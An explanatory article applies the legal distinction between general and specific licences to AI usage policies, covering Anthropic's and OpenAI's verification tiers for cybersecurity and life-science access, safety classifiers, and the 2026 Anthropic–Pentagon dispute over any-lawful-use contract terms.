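# General and Specific Licences for Sensitive Uses of AI: Blanket Rules, Pre-approved Categories and Case-by-Case Waivers

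## What general and specific licences are

Companies that develop AI models publish usage policies, which customers accept by contract and which forbid some uses. Some customers, such as armed forces, intelligence agencies, police, security researchers and biologists who work on dangerous pathogens, have lawful reasons to want a forbidden use. A developer can make exceptions for them in two basic ways. A general licence is a standing permission for a defined category of use or user, and anyone who fits the category may rely on it without applying. A specific licence lets one named applicant do one described thing after a review of the request. Both terms come from older systems of government control, above all economic sanctions and export control.

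A defence ministry might want to use an AI model to translate foreign documents, search its own computer networks for security flaws, and help select targets for attack. If the developer's policy starts from a rule against all military use, whether each request is allowed depends on the form of that rule and of any exceptions to it.

### What each form does with the ministry's requests

A blanket restriction applies to every customer and has no procedure for exceptions. If "no military use" is a blanket restriction, all three of the ministry's requests are refused, including the one for translation. The developer could narrow the rule to "no selection of targets", which would allow the other two uses, but the narrower rule would still have no procedure for exceptions.

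With a general licence, the developer describes a category in advance, such as "government bodies may use the model to translate documents". A ministry that concludes its work fits can start the same day. A category for security testing of the user's own networks would cover the search for flaws, perhaps on condition that the ministry keeps logs. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs American sanctions, calls its general licences "self-executing" because users judge for themselves whether they qualify. A fact sheet from OFAC (2023) explains that people who find their activities within the terms "may proceed without further assurance". A general licence suits targeting less well. A category called "military planning" would cover it, but would also let in every other ministry that thought it qualified, and the developer might never hear of them.

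If the developer insists on specific licences, the ministry has to describe each use and wait for approval. For the translation this is mostly wasted effort, since every reviewer would reach the same answer. For the network search, the application might name the networks, the staff and the dates, and the approval would cover only those. The review is most worthwhile for targeting, because the developer can ask what kinds of target the ministry has in mind, who makes the final decision and how anyone would notice a mistake by the model. It can then refuse or agree on terms.

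A waiver sets aside a rule in one case while the rule otherwise continues to apply. To the ministry it looks like a specific licence, because the ministry receives a letter either way. But a specific licence is the ordinary route under a rule that requires approval, whereas a waiver is an exception to a prohibition. If the developer waives its ban on targeting for one operation, the ban still applies to the next operation and to every other armed force, which can lead to complaints of favouritism. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, warns that excusing some parties and not others can look biased, or be biased. It also advises an agency that has approved many similar waivers to consider rewriting the rule.

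An exemption takes an activity out of the rule. If a policy says that translation does not count as military use, a defence ministry needs no permission to use AI for translation and has no conditions to meet.

Officials do not use these words consistently. ACUS reserves "waiver" for cases where Congress has expressly empowered an agency to excuse someone, and uses "exemption" where the power is only implied. The US Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, counts a "statutory exemption" as a kind of licence. It is safer to classify a rule by what it does than by its title. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2015) does this, treating any agency action that meets its definition of a permit as a permit, whatever the agency calls it.

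### Allowed until withdrawn, or forbidden until approved

ACUS drew on the account of permits in *The Permit Power Revisited*, by the law professors Eric Biber and J.B. Ruhl (2016). The paper defines a permit as permission that an agency grants at its discretion, under a statute, to do what the statute would otherwise prohibit, subject to review by the courts. It places permits on a line between exemptions, where nobody needs permission, and prohibitions, where nobody can get it. General permits are closer to exemptions, and specific ones closer to prohibitions.

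General and specific licences differ in their default. An activity under a general licence is lawful unless the agency withdraws its approval, while one that requires a specific licence is unlawful unless the agency approves it. If a developer never considers a particular ministry's case, the ministry may continue using AI for translation under a general licence, but it may not begin using AI to select targets if that requires a specific licence.

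Several practical differences accompany the default, the most visible being who starts the process. An agency issues a general permit on its own initiative, without an applicant, so it has to anticipate who will use it. The process for a specific permit starts only when somebody applies.

General and specific permits also differ in when the agency assesses the activity. Before issuing a general permit, the agency usually has to make findings about the whole class of activity, such as whether it is likely to cause significant harm. Under a specific-permit system, it can start by writing only procedures and standards, then assess each application as it comes in.

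A general permit in its purest form requires no information from users, while a specific permit can require a lot. Users of a general permit must either accept its terms as written or not use it, whereas applicants for a specific permit can negotiate terms with the agency, which has wide discretion over what it will accept.

The last difference is in how the permits can be challenged. A specific permit ends in an order about a particular applicant, which a court may review. A general permit works more like a rule, as ACUS describes it, and no official makes a decision about the individual user, so anyone who wants to contest it must contest the permit as a whole. Under some American general permits for water pollution, any interested person may also ask the agency to require an individual permit for a particular project, but Biber and Ruhl point out that hardly anyone would know of the project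 without regularly sifting through the notices that users file.

Biber and Ruhl's original 2014 paper was a reply to the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who had called permitting a "racket" for administrative abuse. They accepted that the power is vast and open to abuse, but argued that general permits ease many of Epstein's worries. Their argument has some merit, because a general permit lets anyone who keeps to its conditions act without legal liability, which leaves officials little room to favour one applicant over another. But those officials may know very little about who is using the permit or what they are doing.

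### Exemptions and the forms in between

An exemption and a general licence can feel the same to the user, who goes ahead without asking in both cases, but they differ in law. OFAC describes exempt transactions as ones that the sanctions do not prohibit at all, whereas a general licence authorises something that remains prohibited for everyone outside its terms. The licensor can therefore attach conditions, demand reports, and tighten or withdraw the permission. Under OFAC's licensing rules in the US Code of Federal Regulations, a user who fails to file a required report on time may lose the protection of the general licence and so be in breach of the sanctions. Biber and Ruhl call exemptions safe harbours, because an agency cannot pick out one exempt project and bring it back under regulation.

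They also concede that a general permit is much the same in practice as an exemption if it requires neither application nor notice, so long as the user stays under certain thresholds. A review of their work on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research, argues that the divide between general and specific permits therefore usually matters more than the divide between either one and its neighbour on the spectrum. That seems right for the ministry's translators. It makes little difference to them whether the policy exempts translation or licenses it without conditions, unless the developer asks what they have been translating.

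Some licences combine features of the two main types, most commonly through a notice condition, a term of a general licence that requires the user to register or report before or after acting. In the simplest version, the user tells the agency what it plans and may then proceed unless the agency steps in. Under this condition, the ministry would register the networks it means to test and begin testing, and the developer could stop it.

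Stricter general permits make the user wait for approval. The US Army Corps of Engineers issues "nationwide permits", which are general permits for categories of activity that involve filling wetlands. Some of them require the developer to give notice first, and ACUS notes that the notice may have to include detailed plans for mitigating the damage, and that work may not be able to start until the Corps directly authorises it. A general permit with these conditions has most of the features of a specific one, though the applicant still supplies less information than an individual permit would require. Other general permits are applied more loosely. Regulators have sometimes let surface coal mines take up a general permit after the fact, for work that the operators may not have known was regulated.

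An agency can move only so far along this scale. Biber and Ruhl distinguish features that change by degrees, such as the amount of information a user submits, from features that are either present or absent, such as the right to go to court. If officials examine each use of a general permit closely enough before approving it, a judge may treat the approvals as individual orders and require the procedures that apply to them. American courts have disagreed on whether the public must have notice and a chance to comment each time an oil or gas project uses a general pollution permit.

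In their view, the choice of form depends mainly on how much harm the activity could do, including the cumulative effect of many instances, and on how much the instances vary. They recommend general permits where both are low, specific permits where both are high, and something intermediate for mixed cases. Targeting is clearly high on both counts. The network search looks intermediate, since a ministry testing its own systems does little harm but an intruder could use the same skills. Even translation is less simple than it first appears, because a licence worded for a captured archive would also cover translating millions of intercepted private messages, which is a very different activity. They treat their scheme as a set of defaults that other considerations, such as the burden on small applicants, can shift, and they advise against moving to a general permit because of a single factor,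 especially political resistance.

### When the licensor is a company

Everything that Biber and Ruhl describe rests on a statute, whereas an AI developer's prohibitions and permissions are terms in a contract. How far the ministry can negotiate those terms depends on how it buys the AI. The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that when the US government buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, the seller's standard terms, including its usage policy, are the starting point. An agency that orders through a government-wide contract generally has to take the terms that the central purchaser negotiated, so its position is roughly that of a general licence user. Individually negotiated contracts leave room for tailored permissions.

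The consequences of a breach also differ. A person who breaches OFAC's rules may face civil and sometimes criminal penalties, while a customer that breaches a usage policy can lose access to the model, subject to the contract's terms on notice, time to put things right and disputes. But a company that runs the model on its own servers can also make the forbidden act fail, which few regulators can do. Its safeguards, meaning filters and trained refusals, block outputs regardless of what the contract permits. These safeguards often resemble the policy. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that the risks Meta trained its Llama 2 model to avoid corresponded closely to the uses its policy prohibited. The ministry may therefore need both written permission from the developer and a model that will do the work.

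The company also owes the applicant very little, whereas OFAC has formal duties. Under the rules in the eCFR, OFAC must tell every applicant its decision, which counts as final agency action and can ordinarily be challenged in court. An applicant who is refused may ask OFAC to reconsider on new facts, and any interested person may petition for a new general licence. These protections are modest, since OFAC can revoke any licence at any time and need not consult the public on most of its rules. A developer can leave a request unanswered, refuse without giving reasons, or grant one ministry what it denied another. Anthropic's usage policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, allows tailored contracts with some government customers where the limits and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". A customer can sue over an existing contract but cannot appeal if it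 is refused one.

Developers face some outside pressure to disclose their policies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores them on what they make public, with separate indicators for which uses are allowed, conditionally permitted or banned, and for enforcement statistics. Compliance is voluntary, and a low score harms only a company's reputation.

Applicants to a private developer are not always worse off than applicants to a government licensor. A ministry that one developer turns down can approach another, while a bank that OFAC turns down has no other licensor to try. A ministry is also part of a state, which can change the law or punish the seller. But as Tillipman (2026) points out in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, agreements between two parties lack the accountability, deliberation and permanence of statutes. Outsiders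 had no part in making the rule, and the two parties can change it between themselves.

### Licences for uses and licences for software

In software, "licence" also means the copyright holder's permission to copy, run or modify a program. Every customer of an AI company has one in some form, but it does not by itself settle whether the customer may use the model for targeting.

The two meanings overlap most often with open-weight models, whose developers release the trained parameters for anyone to download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes developers that write use restrictions into the software licence, as Meta does for Llama, from those that publish a separate policy alongside an ordinary licence, as Alibaba does for Qwen. Where the restrictions are part of the licence, a forbidden use can also breach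 that licence. Such restrictions can be hard to enforce, because a developer whose model runs on other people's machines often has no practical way to detect a breach.

Early in 2026 the General Services Administration, the US government's main civilian buying agency, drafted a purchasing clause that also mixed the meanings of "licence". According to the law firm WSGR, the clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", and would have prevailed over the contractor's own terms. It was a software licence in form, but in effect a general licence for every lawful use, written by the customer. The agency substantially revised the draft in June.

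## How AI developers restrict and permit sensitive uses now

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, uses almost all of these forms in its *Usage Policy*. The policy contains bans for every user, conditions that users apply to themselves, programmes that users can apply to join, and a clause that lets the company write separate terms for governments. It binds anyone who submits text to Claude, including people who reach it through a cloud provider or another firm's app. The defence ministry's translations, network tests and targeting would each be treated differently under the policy.

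### One policy, several forms

The strictest part of Anthropic's policy is its list of prohibitions, the Universal Usage Standards. Nobody may use Claude to design or test weapons, or to write software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". For an ordinary customer this is a blanket restriction, because the policy has no application process for a ministry that wants help selecting targets. The ministry can still be a customer, since Anthropic restricts uses rather than industries. Its translators can use Claude without permission as long as their work does not serve a banned use, such as tracking a person without that person's consent.

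Some bans have built-in exemptions. The ban on finding and exploiting security flaws covers only work that the system's owner has not authorised, so it does not apply when the ministry tests its own networks. Other bans allow for specific licences. Users may not bypass the model's restrictions, or train another AI model on its outputs, without Anthropic's prior authorisation, and the policy gives no criteria for granting it.

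Anthropic in effect grants a general licence, with conditions, for uses of Claude in decisions that can affect a person's health, money or legal rights. Its policy lists eleven such areas, including medical diagnosis, credit, hiring and asylum claims. A bank can use Claude to assess loan applications without applying to Anthropic or notifying it. But a qualified person with the power to change each recommendation must review it before the bank acts, and the bank must tell the applicant that AI played a part. A similar rule covers machinery that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to stop the machinery at any time, and the equipment must enforce limits on speed, force or dose independently of the model.

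Anthropic excludes general information about the law or an illness from this category, along with internal research that is not the final recommendation. Where the law permits, an insurer may pay a claim in full without human review, presumably because the claimant loses nothing, but paying only part of a claim requires review. Users judge for themselves whether they qualify, as with OFAC's general licences, but Anthropic does not require them to file a report afterwards.

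The government clause is the closest to a specific licence. It lets Anthropic tailor contracts to each customer's mission and legal powers where it judges the limits and safeguards adequate. The policy does not name the governments that have such contracts or explain how to request one. A contract of this kind is the only way the ministry could get permission for targeting, and similar terms were central to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

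### The government exception of June 2024

In June 2024 Anthropic announced contractual exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies" as it was putting Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet on the Amazon marketplace that serves American intelligence agencies. The exceptions allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity so that diplomats could try to prevent it. All other restrictions stayed in force, including the bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

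The exception also covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applies stricter protections to more capable models. Anthropic would have to make a new decision before offering the agencies a model at a higher level. Few of the permissions described so far have such a limit. The limit seems sensible, since analysis that is harmless with a weak model may be harmful with a strong one.

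This arrangement falls between a general and a specific licence. An agency had to be selected to use the exception, but it then did not need approval for each piece of analysis. Anthropic did not publish the names of the agencies, the test for choosing them, or the exact rule that the exception set aside. That rule was probably the ban on tracking people's location or communications without their consent, which much intelligence work would breach.

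The clause that allows such contracts appears word for word in both Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June of that year, and the current policy. The bans around it have expanded. In 2024 Anthropic forbade customers to produce, modify, design, market or distribute weapons. The current ban adds testing weapons, mounting them on drones and writing software for targeting, which the 2024 policy addressed only by listing "battlefield management applications" among the forbidden ways to track people. The ban on tracking now also covers people's associations and online activities, and data collected earlier. A government contract signed today would therefore have to waive more rules to permit the same work. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, had withdrawn earlier limits on military work by early 2025.

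Anthropic used to forbid police uses by default and now allows them by default. Its 2024 policy banned every official law enforcement application except back-office work and the analysis of data to find missing persons. The current policy instead lists what police may not do, including predictive policing and decisions to investigate, arrest or prosecute. It also bans applications that impair civil liberties and allows the rest. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) described that year's rewording of the police rules as a clarification that did not change what was allowed. That may be true of the uses Anthropic had in mind, but uses it did not foresee are now allowed unless they fall under one of the bans.

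Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, which summarises a report by the news site Semafor, describes frustration within the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement over Anthropic's limits on surveillance. It contrasts these limits with OpenAI's ban on "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may leave room for monitoring that the law authorises.

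In the same 2025 revision, Anthropic dropped its blanket ban on lobbying and campaign content after users complained that it also stopped policy research and civic education. Instead of granting exceptions, the company narrowed the rule to cover only deception, disruption of democratic processes, and voter targeting. ACUS likewise advises agencies to revise a rule when they approve many similar waivers.

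### Rules and filters

Anthropic changes its usage policy by publishing new text, and it changes a safeguard by retraining a model. Neither change brings about the other.

Safeguards can block uses that the rules permit. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a classifier, a smaller AI system, checks requests and answers for protected topics. When it flags a request or answer, the system passes the question to Claude Opus 5, which is weaker at biology. Anthropic sets the boundary with a safety margin, so the classifier also catches questions that are very likely innocent. A student who asked Fable about cell biology therefore got the weaker model despite breaking no rule.

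Anthropic moved the classifier's boundary in August without needing to change its usage policy. It rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In the company's tests, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, although the policy does not ban ordinary drug development. Anthropic says this is because harmful and beneficial work can look alike. The scientists who developed captopril, a treatment for high blood pressure, had to isolate parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request alone gives a filter little evidence of the user's purpose, and Anthropic accepted many false alarms because one missed request could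 help somebody make a biological weapon. The company tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have violated the policy.

Filters can also miss uses that the policy forbids, because many of its rules depend on facts that the text of a request does not contain. A landlord who asks Claude to rank rental applicants, rejects those at the bottom and never tells them that AI was involved breaches Anthropic's conditions, but the request looks the same as one from a landlord who follows them. Similarly, a request to test a server reads the same whether or not the owner has agreed. Anthropic can find such breaches only by other means, such as complaints or account monitoring.

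A contract does not change a model's training either. Anthropic has built a separate version, Claude Gov, for American intelligence agencies, as a representative confirmed in the Gizmodo article.

### One model at two levels

Since June 2026 Anthropic has sold its strongest model in two versions, which makes the separation between rule and filter unusually easy to see. Anthropic said at the launch that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has some safeguards lifted. The current versions are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anyone with a suitable plan can use Fable, but only customers Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, in most applications the system sends cybersecurity questions flagged by the safeguards to the older Opus 4.8 and biology questions to Opus 5.

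Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which covers the previous pair, gives the clearest account of which cybersecurity uses are allowed. Fable 5.1 would look for flaws in software but would not write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. It also did not handle requests for penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system) or for scanning compiled programs. The ministry could therefore use Fable to search its own source code, but its testers would need vetting to get AI help proving that an attacker could use the flaws they found.

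The filters also make the model less useful to people who want nothing dangerous. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding ability, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards running and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Both use the same underlying model, so the gap of about five points is a rough measure of how much the safeguards lower performance on that test.

### Anthropic's verification programmes

Customers get Mythos through one of two programmes, for security work or for the life sciences. An early application form for the security programme, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, was for users who had been blocked from work they believed the policy allowed. Approval is an unusual kind of specific licence because authorised testing was never forbidden. It removes a technical obstacle without changing the rules.

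Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, which replaced a single level of access in October 2026. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking reported flaws, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access, for organisations whose staff attack systems with permission, adds penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. Operating a power grid is not enough to qualify a company for this tier. Applicants must show their authority to test such systems and explain what Red Team Access prevents them from doing.

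Anthropic asks for more evidence for higher tiers of access. An individual who wants Defense Access needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. A government testing team that wants Red Team Access must name its lead, give its approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show that it has certified testers, or supply public evidence of its work or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers proof it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. The organisation must also attest to its own security, including background checks and control over the devices staff use.

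The process begins like a specific licence, but an approved organisation does not need permission for each test. It may do anything its tier allows on its own systems, which makes the arrangement closer to customer approval. It needs further approval for each service it provides to clients. Mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage are banned in every tier, whatever the purpose.

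Anthropic publishes less about refusals. An earlier October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* listed several reasons an organisation might not get access, including the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to share them. It also said Anthropic would be more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The current page does not include this list. A refused applicant can apply again after seven days, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

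The Life Sciences Verification Program lets researchers use Mythos with safeguards set for professional research and development, while all other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed the program and enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government before opening it more widely. The government and Anthropic also jointly review every application for Specialized Access. In 2026, a government export control directive suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though Anthropic later restored access to Fable.

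### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates the present tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, to 10 August. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and Red is for advanced testing and vulnerability research. Like Anthropic, OpenAI still applies its usage policies after approval and does not guarantee access to buyers.

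OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how an organisation applies for access. The organisation fills in a form, the verification company Persona checks that the business is what it claims to be, and OpenAI then makes its own assessment and decides which tier to allow. Even after approval, access is off until an administrator turns it on for particular staff or projects. OpenAI suggests testing whether this has worked by asking the model to build a working exploit for a known flaw on a local machine. With access, the model may build the exploit and confirm that it fails against the patched software, while without access it typically declines and offers a tool for detecting the flaw.

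OpenAI varies its permissions by model as well as by customer, as Anthropic did in 2024. Approval for Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber model needs yet another approval.

OpenAI has replaced individual review with something like a general licence for US government bodies. Its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), published on 10 September, promises Blue to every verified federal, state, local or tribal government entity in the United States. A small town's IT office therefore qualifies whatever its skill in security. Government bodies must still request Red, so OpenAI keeps case-by-case review for work that could do more damage.

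Individuals can get only Blue, and they must keep meeting its conditions. OpenAI requires a paid plan, an identity check proving that the user is at least 18, and a physical security key for signing in. Users who turn off the required account security can lose access and have to reapply. Support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed access from some individual accounts because of its own technical error. It apologised and asked the users to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. By contrast, a holder of an OFAC licence could ask a court to review such a decision.

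| Tier | Who may apply | Main evidence and conditions | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, description of the work, secure login | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of testing work, background checks, controlled devices | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, joint review with the US government | None set |
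| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Identity or business check; individuals also need a hardware key | None given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate eligibility review, single sign-on | None given |

Decision times matter to defenders because they may be responding to an attack already under way. To reduce the effect of the delay, Anthropic gives applicants for its higher tiers access to any lower tier they qualify for while they wait.

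### Microsoft, Google and the cloud

Microsoft required applications for sensitive AI before either programme existed. In 2022 it introduced Limited Access for facial recognition, which required new customers to describe their intended use and wait for approval. It later applied the same idea to the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud. Customers could adjust the content filters within a set range themselves, as under a general licence, but needed Microsoft's approval to switch them off, as under a specific licence.

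Google has relied more on adjustable settings and its own discretion. Developers using its Gemini models could loosen several of the filters themselves, but not the protections against the worst material, such as the sexual abuse of children. Google's December 2024 policy for its generative AI products also allowed the company to make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit outweighed the harm. The policy gave no procedure for requesting an exception, so users had less guidance than applicants to Anthropic or OpenAI.

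Both companies also sell other developers' models through their clouds, but the developer still decides on sensitive uses. A ministry that uses Claude through Microsoft or Google must still apply to Anthropic for verified access. On Google's Agent Platform, it must also accept an extra safety agreement and turn on data sharing with Anthropic. OpenAI likewise requires customers to get its approval to use Daybreak on Amazon's cloud.

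## Blanket prohibitions and permission for any lawful use

Tailored contracts and verification tiers need staff to decide which customers may do what. Developers can avoid most of that work with two simpler rules. A blanket restriction forbids a use to everybody, and an any-lawful-use clause lets a government customer do whatever the law allows. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over which rule should cover mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and two federal courts have reached opposite results on whether it could do so.

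### Where each rule draws the line

A developer applying a blanket restriction only has to decide whether a request falls within the banned use. If it does, the applicant's reasons make no difference. A ministry that wants help selecting targets to repel an invasion gets the same refusal as one planning an invasion. The developer turns away some requests it would have approved on inspection, but it never has to work out whether an applicant is telling the truth.

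An any-lawful-use clause is a general licence that permits a government customer to use the system for any lawful purpose and leaves the customer to judge each use. The ministry could translate documents, test its networks and select targets without asking permission, as long as the targeting complied with the law of armed conflict. The contract adds almost nothing to the ministry's existing legal limits, since it excludes only uses that are already illegal.

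In practice, a clause permitting any lawful use comes very close to an exemption. A developer that agrees to one gives up the kind of control that OFAC keeps over its general licences, because it promises in advance not to add conditions of its own. Unless the contract provides for reports, the developer may also never learn what the customer did.

OFAC also interprets its own licences and can penalise a user who misreads them. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the user is the state, and its own lawyers are the first to decide whether a use is lawful, often in secret. Mistakes can last for years. The National Security Agency began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk with a secret court's approval in 2006, and it was 2015 before a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the programme. A supplier bound by such a clause would have had little ground to object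 before that ruling.

A new statute, or a new interpretation of an old one, can also widen or narrow the permission without the developer's consent. A developer that wants a limit to hold even if Congress changes the law has to write it into the contract.

### Anthropic's two exclusions

By 2026 Anthropic was willing to do military work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the court's opinion, reports that the company had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The intelligence exception of June 2024 had loosened the terms earlier. The Pentagon therefore already had broad permission, and the argument was about the two exclusions.

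In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline. It objected that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

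Officials objected both to the bans and to having to discuss them. During the talks, a senior administration official told the news site Axios that there was a considerable grey area around Anthropic's two categories, and that it was unworkable for the Pentagon to negotiate individual uses with the company or to have Claude block some of them unexpectedly. This is a fair complaint about specific licences, because a commander who had to apply before each doubtful operation might wait too long. It applies less well to Anthropic's position, because the company was defending two fixed exclusions and the Pentagon would have needed to consult it only about borderline cases.

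On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Such a finding lets the government keep a product out of its systems for fear that someone could use it for spying or sabotage. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Hegseth relied on two laws, which Reuters calls unprecedented. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

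### Two statutes and two rulings

Because Hegseth had used two statutes, Anthropic had to bring two cases. The one in the federal district court in San Francisco concerned section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, a law on defence procurement. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation made under that section, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reported that she also found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. Her ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

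Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September a panel of that court upheld Anthropic's designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems presented a risk covered by the act. The majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that had refused these uses, and it rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

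The rulings can both stand because they concern different orders. The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems, while Lin's protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and with contractors outside those systems. The wording of the laws may partly explain the different outcomes. Section 3252 deals with sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the 2018 act covers "any person", a term that more easily includes an American company with no hostile intent.

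Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the petition argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising their disputes with the department.

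The request was evidently still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. These cases show that such reversals happen, but three are a weak basis for a forecast.

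The D.C. Circuit's decision does not require companies to accept an any-lawful-use clause. If the decision stands, however, a supplier that keeps a ban risks more than losing the contract, because the government may treat the ban as a security risk.

### What OpenAI accepted instead

OpenAI accepted the department's general rule and set its limits within that rule. On 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, it announced an agreement that allowed the department to use its models in classified systems for all lawful purposes. The agreement barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. OpenAI said the contract referred to those laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limit. OpenAI also kept control of its safeguards. After public criticism, it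 added a term barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought personal data.

The Pentagon thus accepted written limits from OpenAI on both subjects that it would not let Anthropic exclude. But OpenAI's limit on weapons was based on the government's own rules, whereas Anthropic's ban applied regardless of those rules. This suggests that the dispute was at least partly about whether a supplier may set its own limits. xAI, which makes the Grok models, had accepted the all-lawful-use standard for classified work a few days before OpenAI.

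### The clause for civilian buyers

Meanwhile, the General Services Administration (GSA) was drafting its own terms. Agencies usually start from the supplier's standard terms, but the GSA's draft of 6 March 2026 would have reversed this. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the Pentagon's ultimatum, which had expired a week earlier, as background to the draft.

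The draft's licence for any lawful purpose, which the supplier could not have tightened or withdrawn later, worked together with two other provisions. One gave the clause precedence over the supplier's own terms, so any limits there on lawful government purposes would probably have had no effect, in WSGR's reading. The other, quoted in Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), required that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies.

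The ban on refusals was the most ambitious of the three because it was meant to make the safeguards conform to the contract. Gibson Dunn expected it to limit how far a supplier could filter or adjust outputs beyond what the law requires.

Many firms that sell AI to the government do not make the models. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a company with 200 staff that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have had to certify that the developer of the underlying model complied with every provision, although its only agreement with that developer was a standard contract it could not negotiate. In effect, it would have granted the government a wider licence than the one it held.

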